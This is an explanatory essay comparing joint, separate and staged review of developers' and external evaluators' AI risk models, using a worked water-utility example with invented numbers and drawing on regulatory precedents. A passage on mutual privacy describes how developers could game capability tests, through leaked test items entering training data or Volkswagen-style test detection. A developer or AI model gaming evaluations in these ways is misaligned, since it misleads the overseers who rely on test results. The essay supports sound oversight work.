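# Joint or Separate Review of a Developer's and an External Evaluator's Risk Models

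## How one decision comes to rest on two risk models

Before a company releases a powerful AI system, somebody has to decide whether the release is safe enough. This decision-maker may be a committee inside the company, its board or a government regulator. The harms at issue are severe ones, such as an attack on a hospital's computer network or an epidemic that someone starts deliberately with the AI system's help. Past records give little guidance on how likely such events are, because the events are rare and the AI systems are new. What the decision-maker can use instead is a risk model: an explicit account of how the AI system could lead to harm, with the steps along the way, the assumptions behind them and, where possible, probabilities. (A risk model in this sense is a piece of analysis. It has nothing to do with the "language model" under assessment.)

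The company developing an AI system and an external evaluator that tests it may each produce a risk model, an account of the dangers the system poses, and the two may differ. People who wrote neither risk model should review them. One panel could review both together, two panels could take one each, or separate reviews could come first and a joint one afterwards. The choice affects what the decision-maker learns when the risk models disagree.

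### What goes into a risk model

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes risk modelling as two tasks that belong together. Scenario building traces the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps. This description draws on the work of the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 defined risk as a triplet: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be.

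For deliberate misuse, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break each scenario into four factors: how many people or groups attempt this kind of attack, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely they are to succeed at every tactic the attack requires, and how much damage a success does. They estimate the factors once for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI and again for a world in which they have the AI system. The difference is the part of the risk that the AI system adds. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compress much the same idea into a formula for the expected yearly harm from one attack pathway $j$:

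$$E[H_j] = N_j \times P_{\text{success},j} \times h_j$$

Here $N_j$ is the number of attempts a year, $P_{\text{success},j}$ the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $h_j$ the harm from one success. Where an attack has several stages that must all succeed, $P_{\text{success},j}$ is the product of the stages' probabilities, each conditional on success in the stages before it. The team subtracts the harm expected without AI, adds up the pathways, and multiplies by a factor for how the AI system is released. That factor is 1 for ordinary public access through an interface, lower for restricted access, and possibly above 1 if the developer publishes the system's weights, since anyone could then copy it and remove its protections. The paper's own values are only illustrations, and the evidence on biological risk is described as too thin to support a number.

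A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. Its result bears mostly on one term of the formula, the chance of success. It does not measure how many people want to attack a hospital, or how many of them would use this AI system to do it. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model and object to treating them as its output. This distinction is easy to overlook in practice because, as Murray and colleagues point out, developers' safety frameworks mostly set their thresholds on capabilities rather than risk.

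Even when a test informs a term in a risk model, someone has to turn the score into a probability. Murray and colleagues ask experts how likely it is that a criminal group with full access to an AI system could develop a certain kind of malicious software, if a given task were the hardest one the system could solve. They aim to repeat the question for about five tasks of rising difficulty and then interpolate. Because this step relies on expert judgment, two teams that agree on every test result can still disagree about the probability.

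*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives a fuller example, a risk model for epidemics caused by lone attackers. The model has six parameters: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share whom the authorities would catch or stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the deaths if it does. Righetti then supposes that a trial has shown an AI system enabling an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to synthesise influenza, and that the system could also help with satisfactory attack plans. This changes two parameters for those graduates: the share able to make a virus rises from about 1 to about 11 per cent, and the share who would try doubles. His estimate of the yearly probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15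 per cent to about 1 per cent. The trial would measure the first change fairly directly, but the second is a judgement about human behaviour, and the other four parameters rest on case studies, comparisons with other fields and expert opinion.

### Facts, risk models and reviews

People use "third-party assessment" for several jobs. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research distinguishes fact generation, such as running a capability test or trying to break into a company's servers, from evidence analysis, which means working out what the facts imply about risk. He thinks the skills are so different that it is not obvious any one organisation should do both. He also suspects that outsiders should generate only a small share of the facts that matter, with the developer reporting the rest.

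Shlegeris also distinguishes producers from reviewers, and this distinction is independent of his first. In his table of real projects, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, is a producer when it runs dangerous-capability evaluations and a reviewer when it assesses a risk report by the developer Anthropic. He also lists AI Lab Watch, a project that rates AI companies on safety, as a producer, even though it generates no facts of its own. He seems to mean that a producer makes its own assessment, while a reviewer assesses someone else's work.

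Together, the two distinctions separate three activities: producing facts, producing a risk model from facts and judgement, and reviewing someone else's risk model. An outside body that runs tests and hands over the scores has only produced facts. The choice between joint and separate review arises once the evaluator draws a conclusion about harm from its findings, because it then has a risk model for a panel to examine.

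The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, makes a related distinction between confirmatory and robustness assessments in its report on third-party assessments. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders work within the developer's framework and check whether the developer's reasoning is sound. They may re-run the developer's tests, check whether a test measures what it is meant to measure (a quiz on pathogens may measure only general knowledge of microbiology), or follow the whole argument from results to safety conclusion, looking for weak inferences. In a robustness assessment, outsiders apply their own methods to the same AI system and check whether the safety conclusion still holds.

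A confirmatory assessment is thus a review, while a robustness assessment produces new work that may grow into a second risk model. The Frontier Model Forum holds that confidence should increase when independent parties reach similar conclusions by different methods. It also concedes that, without technical standards, assessors design their studies so differently that their results are hard to compare. Disagreement is therefore difficult to interpret, because the two parties may disagree about the danger or may have measured different things.

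In one institutional design that Touzet and colleagues sketch, the developer builds the only risk model, independent experts audit it, and a regulator compares the result with a limit fixed in advance. Adding a second risk model would give the regulator two results to compare with the limit, and one could be above it while the other is below.

### A worked example

Suppose that a developer wants to release an AI system and that the worry is a successful attack on a water utility. The developer and the external evaluator both calculate the expected number of harmful events a year in the same way:

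$$\text{events a year} = \text{attempts} \times \text{share using the AI system} \times \text{added chance of success} \times \text{safeguard failure rate}$$

The added chance of success is how much the AI system, without safeguards, raises an attacker's probability of succeeding. The safeguard failure rate is the fraction of cases in which attackers get that help despite refusals, filters and account bans. All the numbers in the table are invented.

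| Term | Developer | External evaluator | Evaluator ÷ developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Share using the AI system | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Added chance of success | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Safeguard failure rate | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Expected harmful events a year | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 100 |

The developer expects one such event in 5,000 years and the evaluator expects one in 50. This hundredfold gap comes from three terms in the models, which differ by factors of 2.5, 10 and 4. If the decision-maker will accept at most one event in 1,000 years, the AI system passes by a factor of five on the developer's figures and fails by a factor of twenty on the evaluator's.

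Two separate panels could each review one risk model and find it reasonable. The first might find that the developer ran sensible tests, that its staff got past the safeguards in one attempt out of ten, and that a fifth is a fair guess at the share of attackers who would use the AI system. The second might find that the evaluator spent longer drawing out the AI system's abilities, hired more skilled people to attack the safeguards, and had grounds for expecting half of attackers to use it. Neither panel would have made a mistake, but the decision-maker would have two favourable verdicts and still face the same hundredfold gap between the risk models.

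Estimates in this field vary so widely that both panels could miss an error this large, especially if they ask only whether a figure is defensible. Righetti's 90 per cent interval for his yearly epidemic probability runs from 0.15 to about 13 per cent in the scenario with AI help, so even one careful author's upper bound is roughly 85 times his lower bound. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed his report and supplied their own numbers for his parameters. Their medians were fairly close to his (0.6 per cent against his 1 per cent in that scenario), but their intervals were also wide. He also cites pairs of specialists on nuclear terrorism and on laboratory accidents who used similar risk models and reached vastly different conclusions.

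The decision-maker could average the two results. The ordinary mean is about 0.01 and the geometric mean is 0.002, both above the limit, though with a limit of 0.005 the two averages would lead to opposite decisions. Comparing the models term by term is more informative. If the evaluator is right only about the added chance of success, the developer's figure rises to 0.002 and the AI system fails. If the evaluator is right only about the share of attackers, the figure is 0.0005, and if right only about the safeguards, it is 0.0008. The system passes in both cases. If the evaluator is right about both of those terms but wrong about the added chance of success, the figure is again 0.002 and the system fails. The decision therefore depends most on the capability term, the added chance of success, but somebody has to compare the two risk models side by side to see that.

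Real disagreements are messier than this one. The two safeguard failure rates, for example, might not conflict. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A team of testers tries to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and the paper plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent instead of giving a single failure rate. On a curve like that, 0.1 could be correct after an afternoon's effort and 0.4 after a fortnight's.

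The two risk models might also lack a common set of terms, for example if one concerns lone amateurs and the other organised criminals. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes attacks that nobody attempts without AI, for which the baseline numbers of actors and attempts are both zero, and wholly new kinds of attack, which need a different modelling approach. In such cases, it may be impossible to compare the two models row by row in a table. It is also generous to assume that the limit is numerical. Anterola and colleagues compared developers' thresholds for cyber risk and found that Google DeepMind's depends on added expected harm while OpenAI's depend on what the AI system can do, so the same capability can cross one developer's threshold but not another's.

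### Joint, separate and staged review

In a separate review, one panel examines the developer's risk model and the evidence behind it, and another examines the evaluator's. The panels can work at the same time, and each writes a verdict only on the risk model it examined. A panel might look at test results from the other side, but it does not judge the risk model that the other side built from them. No one is responsible for comparing the two risk models until both verdicts reach the decision-maker.

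In a joint review, a single panel has both risk models and the evidence for each from the start, and it can question both teams. It writes one verdict, which can draw on both models. In the worked example, the panel might accept the evaluator's 0.01 for the added chance of success, prefer the developer's 0.2 for the share of attackers, and decide that the evidence narrows the safeguard failure rate only to between 0.1 and 0.4. Expected events would then lie between 0.002 and 0.008 a year. That whole range is above the limit, so the panel could tell the decision-maker that the AI system exceeds it without settling the failure rate.

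A staged review begins with two panels, each of which examines one risk model and records its verdict before either panel assesses the other model. A single panel, made up of members of the first two or of new people, then receives both risk models and the recorded verdicts, and writes the final verdict. The earlier verdicts stay on file unchanged, so the decision-maker can see which judgements changed once the models were reviewed together. Murray and colleagues collect estimates in a similar order. Their experts answer individually, discuss the answers as a group and then revise them, and only the revised figures go into the result. However, those experts are producing numbers for a risk model, while a review panel is assessing two models that other people have finished.

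## The case for one panel reviewing both

Nobody seems to have argued at length for joint review of AI risk models, so the case for it has to draw on reasoning about the task itself and on fields where people already compare rival analyses. It rests on four claims about what one panel can do that two panels either cannot do or would do less well.

### One standard of proof

Two panels may differ in how much evidence they require. One might accept any figure that a competent analyst could defend, while the other accepts only figures that a test supports. Suppose that each verdict is a score, that $q_D$ and $q_E$ are the true merits of the developer's and the evaluator's risk models, and that $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the leniency of the two panels. The difference between the verdicts is then

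$$V_D - V_E = (q_D - q_E) + (s_1 - s_2)$$

The second bracket is a panel effect, the part of a verdict that depends on which panel gave it. A decision-maker who receives verdicts from two panels cannot tell how much of the difference comes from merit and how much from leniency. With one panel, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are equal, so the bracket is zero.

This holds only if the panel is equally strict with both teams. Experiments on side-by-side judgement can help assess whether it would be. A panel that distrusts companies might demand more of the developer, but joint review puts both judgements in one document, where a reader can notice the double standard.

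A single panel can also decide what each side has to prove and how much testing effort is enough. An evaluator can support a high estimate of the AI system's abilities by showing that the system completed a task. A developer who wants to support a low estimate has to show that the system failed and that it would also have failed under more determined testing. If one panel treats a failed test as proof of inability and another treats a single success as proof of ability, both rules may look reasonable. The two risk models can then both pass review on conflicting evidence.

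### Tracing a disagreement to its source

In the worked example of the water utility, the terms multiply, so the logarithms of the ratios between the two teams' figures add up:

$$\log_{10} 100 = \log_{10} 2.5 + \log_{10} 10 + \log_{10} 4 \approx 0.4 + 1.0 + 0.6$$

On this scale, half of the gap comes from the added chance of success, 30 per cent from the safeguards and 20 per cent from the share of attackers using the AI system. A joint panel can use this breakdown to decide where to spend its time, and can then ask both teams whether they tested the same version of the system, with the same tools and for the same length of time. A panel with only one risk model can list the assumptions and work out how much each matters, but it cannot tell which ones another competent team would dispute.

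Environmental regulators have long had to choose among mathematical models that make conflicting predictions about, for example, how a pollutant spreads or how many cancers it causes. *Model Selection and Use*, a chapter of a 2007 National Academies report on modelling at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes how Morales and colleagues fitted a set of simple statistical models to Taiwanese data on arsenic in drinking water. Their estimates of the benchmark dose, from which regulators derive a reference dose, varied more than tenfold. The models used the same cancer data, so the spread had to come from how each model handled age and exposure and whether the analysts added the wider Taiwanese population as a comparison group. Many of the models fitted the data about equally well, so a reviewer who saw only one of them could easily have approved it.

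The arsenic case also shows a limit of this argument. The researchers knew which choices drove the results but still could not determine from the data which choice was right. Tracing a disagreement narrows a dispute about the total to one or two assumptions, which is useful to a decision-maker even if the dispute continues. It may also bring the two sides closer, and two rival studies of earthquake hazard at American nuclear plants are the fullest test of how often it does.

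### Pathways that one risk model lacks

Expected harm adds up across pathways, so omitting one has the same effect as setting its risk to zero. Suppose the developer relaxes its safeguards for approved security firms, and the evaluator's risk model includes attackers who steal those firms' accounts. If this pathway contributes 0.0015 events a year, the developer's total should be 0.0017 instead of 0.0002. The corrected total exceeds the limit of 0.001, even if every number in the developer's risk model is correct. A panel that reviews only the developer's work has to think of the stolen accounts itself, whereas a joint panel can read about them in the evaluator's risk model. The evaluator can also miss pathways, since the developer may know about uses of the AI system that it has never mentioned to the evaluator.

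The National Academies also describe EPA's work on mercury. The agency wanted to know how far cutting emissions from coal-fired power plants would reduce mercury in fish. Its national model assumed that concentrations in fish fall immediately and in proportion to any drop in mercury arriving from the air, and it left out all other sources. EPA then applied more detailed models to five well-studied ecosystems. One of these models followed the change over time and counted mercury washed in with eroded soil. Comparing it with the national model makes the missing delay and the missing sources plain. EPA already knew about these gaps but used the national model because no other could cover the whole country. The comparison helped the agency judge how much the simplifications mattered, and the agency found that results for individual ecosystems were highly sensitive to uncertain parameters.

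A careful reviewer can look for omissions without a rival analysis. EPA's *Report of the Agency Task Force on Environmental Regulatory Modeling* (1994) lists questions for reviewers of a single model, including whether the model omits or oversimplifies key processes and how its approach compares with that of existing models. Joint review makes this easier because the panel has an alternative already written by a team that has worked with the AI system, and doesn't have to think of one itself.

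### Sparing the decision-maker

According to a National Academies chapter, officials who rely on a model may know little about its inner workings, but they typically ask about its assumptions, the quality of its inputs and how much the results depend on uncertain factors. The chapter urges modellers to state openly what happens when a doubtful assumption changes.

A joint panel can work out how large the added chance of success, $c$, must be to reach the limit of 0.001 expected events a year under each risk model. With the developer's figures for everything else, expected events a year are $10 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 \times c = 0.2c$, which reaches the limit at $c = 0.005$. With the evaluator's figures, they are $10 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 \times c = 2c$, which reaches it at $c = 0.0005$. The panel could report that the AI system meets the limit if $c$ is below 0.0005 and exceeds it if $c$ is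 above 0.005, whichever team is right about attackers and safeguards. Between those values, the answer depends on which team is right. Two separate panels would have to exchange figures to report this, because each has only one team's.

The panel could end up taking over the decision. In the task force's 1994 scheme, EPA has reviewers examine how a model is built and, where appropriate, how it is applied. Choosing among available models is part of the regulatory decision, which belongs to the responsible official and is not subject to peer review. In the worked example, the limit lies between the two teams' results, so a panel that picks one risk model over the other has more or less decided on the release. A conditional report of the kind above partly avoids this by leaving the decision-maker to set the limit and choose how much doubt to accept.

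### Risk cases in safety engineering

The published proposals nearest to joint review come from critics of safety cases. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out the main criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argues that people trying to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret ambiguous evidence as support. She wants safety analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

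Leveson draws on the Nimrod Review (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all fourteen people on board died. Haddon-Cave concluded that the aircraft's safety case had been the best chance to catch the design flaws behind the fire, and that the people preparing it missed them partly because they assumed an aircraft with decades of service was safe. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases".

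Haddon-Cave's risk case is the safety case under a new name, refocused on hazards, and not a second document by a rival author. Leveson too is mainly concerned with what an analysis sets out to show. So neither of them has to settle who would judge between two opposing documents.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) suggests evaluating a risk case, a structured argument that the AI system is not safe enough, alongside the developer's safety case. It compares the process to a trial, in which a prosecution describes plausible ways the system could cause a catastrophe and a defence tries to show that they are implausible. Since a court hears both sides, the comparison implies joint review. But the proposal is brief, and it covers the two sides' roles in more detail than the question of who should judge.

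A risk case also differs from an external evaluator's risk model. The prosecutor who makes it argues one side, whereas an evaluator should report a low risk if it finds one. A risk case may also succeed by showing that a catastrophe is plausible without estimating its probability, and the panel would then have no second estimate to compare with the developer's. The trial is therefore a better precedent for finding missing pathways than for comparing estimates.

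### Competing models in environmental regulation

EPA's Science Advisory Board gave the clearest advice to put rival models side by side. It recommended that EPA's database of environmental models show competing models in a comparison table like those used to sell cars. The database held more than 100 entries when the National Research Council's *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007) described it, although additions had largely stopped in 2004. The table would help someone choose a tool by showing, for example, that one model includes a time lag and another does not. It would not establish which model had given the right answer in a disputed case, and the recommendation does not involve a panel.

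EPA's *Training Module on the Application of Best Modeling Practices* covers a situation closer to that of a developer and an evaluator. It notes that interested parties may propose their own models and produce alternative risk assessments, as the pesticide industry did with an exposure model called CARES. It also says that applying several models can show how sensitive the results are to modelling choices and how far to trust any one model. Evaluating the models collectively may be appropriate in some cases, according to the module, though deadlines and budgets may rule out a full evaluation of every alternative. The module doesn't specify who should evaluate them, but it advises teams to fix their selection criteria before they start selecting. A joint panel could likewise agree on its standard of proof before it reads either risk model.

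EPA's *Peer Review Handbook* (2015) supports parts of the case for a single panel. Under the handbook, work by outside organisations, including industry and environmental groups, should be considered for peer review if it is important to an EPA decision. For influential work, EPA prefers panels to separate written reviews when time and money allow, because panel members can inform one another. That reason supports discussion among reviewers, but it would apply equally to two panels with one risk model each. EPA allows the same person to review several products but prefers rotation, partly because reviewers who are used repeatedly can lose their impartiality or the appearance of it. This preference concerns a series of reviews over time, so it neither supports nor rules out giving two rival products to one panel.

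EPA's *Approaches for Expressing and Resolving Differing Scientific Opinions* (2020) recommends vigorous internal discussion and exploring different plausible explanations because this helps the agency anticipate counter-arguments. The EPA and National Research Council texts thus support comparison but don't recommend a joint panel. Only the 2024 proposal for AI risk cases implies that one body should hear both sides.

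### Splitting the difference

A panel whose members disagree may settle on a figure halfway between those of the two risk models because it is the easiest one to agree on. This can happen even if the panel works term by term. If it takes the geometric mean of the two teams' figures for every term, the result is exactly the geometric mean of the two totals. If it takes the ordinary mean of every term, the result is about 0.005 events a year, roughly half the ordinary mean of the totals. Either way, the report would look like detailed analysis, but the panel would only have averaged the two teams' figures.

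Averaging the two totals also rewards exaggeration. If a panel is known to use the geometric mean, a developer can halve the final figure by dividing its own estimate by four, and an evaluator can undo this by multiplying its estimate by four. The ordinary mean depends mostly on the larger number, so exaggeration helps the evaluator much more than the developer.

The usual remedy is to make the panel give a reason for each figure. A middle value may well be right, but it needs evidence of its own. If the two safeguard failure rates differ only because one team's testers kept trying for longer, a panel that chooses 0.2 is making a claim about how long real attackers persist and should have grounds for it.

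Bayesian model averaging is a more principled way to combine models. It weights each model by how well it fits the data, and the weight can be read as the probability that the model is the true one. For arsenic, the National Academies prefer this to choosing the best-fitting model, though they cite known problems with averaging and advise deciding case by case. For AI risk models, there is very little outcome data from which to calculate weights. The panel would have to choose them by judgement, and using equal weights for lack of a better option would be splitting the difference again.

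Under separate review, the decision-maker faces the same temptation to average the two totals, can do so just as easily as a joint panel, and knows less about what went into them. Joint review therefore handles this objection better, provided that the panel has to publish its reasons.

### When both risk models are wrong

A rule can forbid arbitrators from splitting the difference, as in Major League Baseball salary disputes, where they must choose either the player's figure or the club's. A joint panel under such a rule would have to choose one risk model even if it believed neither. Morales and colleagues warned of a similar problem with models of arsenic risk, where choosing one model and ignoring the uncertainty about that choice leads to too much confidence in the result.

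A panel free to reject both risk models may still overlook an error they share. In the worked example, both teams assume ten attempts a year, so a side-by-side comparison gives the panel no reason to discuss that figure. If the true number is 100, the developer's total rises to 0.002 and the AI system fails on both sets of figures. Such errors are quite likely when two teams read the same threat reports or consult the same experts. Averaging the two models does not correct the error either, because both contain it.

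Some of the questions in EPA's 1994 guidance would catch such errors. Reviewers should ask for the basis of every key assumption, disputed or not, the range of possible alternatives, and how a model's results compare with measurements. In the mercury study, EPA's detailed model predicted too little mercury in the fish of one body of water, too much in another and about the right amount in two more. EPA could discover this because there were fish to measure, though the measurements had wide margins of error. For attacks carried out with an AI system's help, a panel can check some terms in a similar way, for instance by looking up recorded attacks on utilities or by having people attack the safeguards. It has much less evidence about how many attackers will choose to use the system.

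A joint panel therefore needs time set aside to examine the assumptions the two teams share, and a clear right to conclude that both teams are wrong. Even then, it gets only one chance to question the figure of ten attempts, whereas two separate panels would get two.

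## The case for separate reviews

Separate review gives a second chance to question a shared assumption, but there are more direct arguments for it. As with joint review, nobody seems to have published the full case for AI risk models. Work on audits, confidentiality and peer review suggests five arguments, each of which has a serious reply.

### Reading one risk model through the other

A joint panel has to read one risk model first, and its members may then treat that model's figures and its way of dividing the problem into terms as normal when they read the other. In the water-utility example, the developer expects a fifth of attackers to use the AI system and the evaluator expects half. Members who read the developer's model first will probably ask why the evaluator's figure is so high, and members who read the evaluator's first will ask why the developer's is so low. Both questions are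 fair, but each requires the team whose model was read second to justify its figure. The field has no agreed template that would correct for this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus.

Even a moderate pull towards the earlier document could decide the outcome. Suppose the panel's final figure lies a third of the way, on a logarithmic scale, from the total it read first to the total it read second:

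$$\text{developer first: } 0.0002 \times 100^{1/3} \approx 0.0009 \qquad \text{evaluator first: } 0.02 \div 100^{1/3} \approx 0.0043$$

With a limit of 0.001 events a year, the AI system passes if the panel starts with the developer's risk model and fails if the panel starts with the evaluator's. The one-third figure is invented, and the effect itself is an inference about how reviewers would behave. Experiments are needed to measure how far discussion and other people's figures shift a judgement.

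Even with separate reviews, a panel that reads only the developer's risk model sees the problem as the developer divides it up. But separate reviews keep one framing from absorbing the other, so the decision-maker sees the full disagreement. A joint panel can get part of this benefit if half its members read the evaluator's work first and everyone writes down an opinion before the panel meets.

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for how federal agencies review the science they publish. Under its *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005), an agency may collect a letter from each reviewer or convene a panel to write a collaborative report. OMB considers letters quicker, and more suitable when a draft covers a single discipline or when showing a sensitive draft to a public panel too early could do harm. Like EPA, it prefers panels when time and resources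 allow. For the most influential assessments, the published review must either summarise the group's views, including any dissent, or reproduce the individual comments word for word.

OMB's choice is about how the reviewers of one document should work, and doesn't settle whether they should also read a rival document. Six people could read both risk models and still write individual reports. This would protect them from one another's influence, but not from any effect of reading one risk model before the other. OMB also suggests that reviewers with competing scientific views may sharpen a review. On a joint panel, members who already leaned towards different approaches would be less likely to adopt the same frame without noticing.

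### Equal standing for unequal evidence

The table for the worked example lists one figure from each team for every term but doesn't show where the figures came from. Suppose the developer estimated from years of records about banned accounts that a fifth of attackers would use the AI system, while the evaluator estimated from conversations with five specialists that half would. A panel that gives the two estimates equal weight might settle on their geometric mean, about 0.32.

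Suppose instead that the panel judges the developer's figure to be good to within about 25 per cent and the evaluator's to within a factor of 2.5. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, these correspond to standard errors of roughly 0.1 and 0.4. The usual statistical practice is to weight each estimate by the inverse of its variance, which gives the developer's figure a weight of

$$w_D = \frac{1/0.1^2}{1/0.1^2 + 1/0.4^2} = \frac{100}{106.25} \approx 0.94$$

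and a combined estimate of about 0.21. The evaluator could just as easily have the better data, for instance if it watched dozens of people attempt an attack while the developer relied on a quiz. In either case the side with weaker evidence gains from sharing a page with the stronger one. A company or campaign group could even exploit this by commissioning a thin risk model to make a well-supported one look contested.

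This argument is also an inference, and it counts against separate review too, because two favourable verdicts look even more alike than two figures do. A panel that sees only the evaluator's five conversations, and doesn't know that the developer has account records, might reasonably call the conversations the best evidence available. Somebody has to compare the evidence behind the two estimates to find out that one deserves sixteen times the weight of the other.

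Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draw on a workshop of 22 experts and favour comparing risk models. They too expect differences between models to show which assumptions matter most, and they see promise in Bayesian model averaging, which has given well-calibrated results in weather forecasting. However, AI risk models lack the plentiful outcomes that weather forecasters can check their predictions against.

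Researchers can check some parts of a risk model. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing risk models with trials, such as those measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers complete a challenge. A joint panel could use such a trial to weight the two teams' figures for the added chance of success, and weight their figures for the share of attackers differently. The panel's instructions could also follow OMB's advice that reviewers distinguish scientific facts from professional judgements and explain how much each uncertainty affects the conclusion.

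### Different questions and different experts

Two risk models can appear to disagree because they address different questions. Shlegeris distinguishes between assessing whether a developer is handling current risks adequately and assessing whether it is on track to handle later ones. He thinks current risks will probably be inconsequential until shortly before they become severe, so a reassuring assessment of today's risks may be a poor guide to next year's. Assessing preparedness requires much more contentious assumptions about the future. If the developer's risk model covers next month's release and the evaluator's covers the AI systems of the next two years, they could reach different conclusions and both be right.

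The two risk models may also have different aims. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between checking whether a company complies with its own safety framework and whether the framework, as the company applies it, is adequate for the risks. A developer may have built its risk model to show compliance, while an evaluator's estimate of total harm is more relevant to adequacy.

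Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper nearly agreed that the field should expect to need several risk models. Judging whether an AI system has crossed a threshold requires a model that is clear around that threshold, while choosing between safeguards requires one that traces how each safeguard would reduce the harm. The evidence needed may also differ. Enforcing a threshold may require cautious upper-bound estimates, but a lower bound or even a rough direction may be enough for setting priorities. In the worked example, the evaluator's 0.02 might be a deliberately cautious estimate and the developer's 0.0002 a central one. If the evaluator's central estimate were 0.002, the gap between the two central estimates would be tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

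Different questions also need different reviewers. Someone who can tell whether a hacking test was well designed may know little about how criminals choose their targets. According to the workshop's participants, few people have both deep knowledge of a field and enough understanding of AI development. Two specialist panels might therefore be easier to assemble than one panel that covers everything.

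But somebody has to read both documents to notice that the questions differ. Separate panels could each find a risk model fit for its own purpose, leaving the decision-maker to mistake 0.0002 and 0.02 for conflicting answers to the same question. A joint panel can start by asking each team what period its estimate covers and whether the figure is a central estimate or an upper bound. If the answers show that the totals are not comparable, the panel should not compare them. The models may still agree in part because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, two risk models with very different estimates of annual damage can rank the available interventions in the same order.

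The shortage of experts may favour joint review. OMB notes that different reviewers may take different chapters of a large report. On a joint panel, security specialists could judge both teams' safeguard figures while criminologists judged both teams' attacker figures. Separate panels would each need their own security specialists and criminologists. Separate review makes most sense when one document is about preparedness and the other is about a release next month, because the decision-maker does not have to reconcile them before deciding on the release.

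### Secrets on both sides

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the confidentiality problem a formal definition. In slightly adapted notation, let $P_D$ be the information that the developer wants to keep from the evaluator, and $R_E$ the information that the evaluator requires from the developer. Let $P_E$ and $R_D$ be the same sets with the roles reversed. A mutual privacy problem exists when

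$$P_D \cap R_E \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_D \neq \varnothing$$

Each side needs information that the other wants to withhold. The developer's secrets include the AI system's weights, its training methods and the details of its safeguards, which attackers could use to get around those safeguards. The evaluator's secrets include its test items and scoring methods. If test items reach the developer, they can end up in training data, and a high score is then no longer evidence of a general ability. Some items, such as those that test skills relevant to national security, are dangerous in themselves.

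A developer that knows the test in detail can also prepare for it. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, which fitted cars with software that detected the official US emissions test and weakened the emission controls at all other times. They point out that an AI developer would not need such software, because developers usually know when tests are taking place and keep control of the AI system. Evaluators commonly send their questions to the system through the developer's own servers and have to trust that nobody is recording them. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore hold back their fully private test set and use a "semi-private" one for commercial AI systems.

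To decide whether the added chance of success is 0.001 or 0.01, a joint panel may have to examine both the evaluator's private test items and the developer's private results. One leak could then expose both. The panel could also unintentionally reveal a test item by asking the developer why its AI system solved that task.

The panel's published verdict raises a further problem, which Shlegeris calls "evidence-laundering", meaning that a report's conclusion relies on facts the report does not state. An assessor does this by writing that things look fine on the basis of private facts. Publishing a plain fact that readers cannot check does not count, because readers need only trust that the assessor isn't lying about it. Shlegeris does not mean the term as a criticism and expects to replace it. The practice lets a developer share commercially sensitive material with someone who can use it to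 answer an outsider's question.

His table of projects also distinguishes the company's hidden facts from the assessor's. Some of the assessor's facts are hidden in dangerous-capability evaluations by METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, and some of the company's are hidden in METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. No project in the table has hidden facts of both kinds. A joint panel's verdict could well have both, and outside readers could not then check the case for either risk model.

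Bucknall and colleagues also suggest the best reply, which is to use a neutral intermediary who can see the whole evaluation and passes each party only the information it needs. A joint panel could be that intermediary. The developer and the evaluator would not have to show each other anything, but both would have to trust the panel, and the developer would have to give up some control. Technology cannot yet replace that trust. In one demonstration, a secure enclave (a protected area of a chip) allowed a private evaluation, but it handled only benchmark tests and still revealed the AI system's architecture to the evaluator.

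Keeping the secrets apart can also cause evaluators to miss problems. After an early audit by METR, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about the audit's methods. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators deeper access, even though they will sometimes rediscover what the developer already knows. A joint panel could also catch such gaps, because it can compare the evaluator's methods with the developer's knowledge without revealing either to the other side.

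Separate panels would not fully separate the developer's confidential information from the evaluator's. A panel assessing the evaluator's risk model would still need the developer to tell it which version of the AI system was tested and what safeguards were in place. The decision-maker would also receive two verdicts based on undisclosed facts, and nobody could explain why they differ. Participants in the 2026 workshop favoured disclosure in tiers, with general findings going to a wide audience and sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies. They thought the structure of a risk model was often more useful to share than its parameter values, which can be more sensitive. A joint panel could therefore publish the list of terms and say which ones the teams dispute, while keeping the test items and internal results private.

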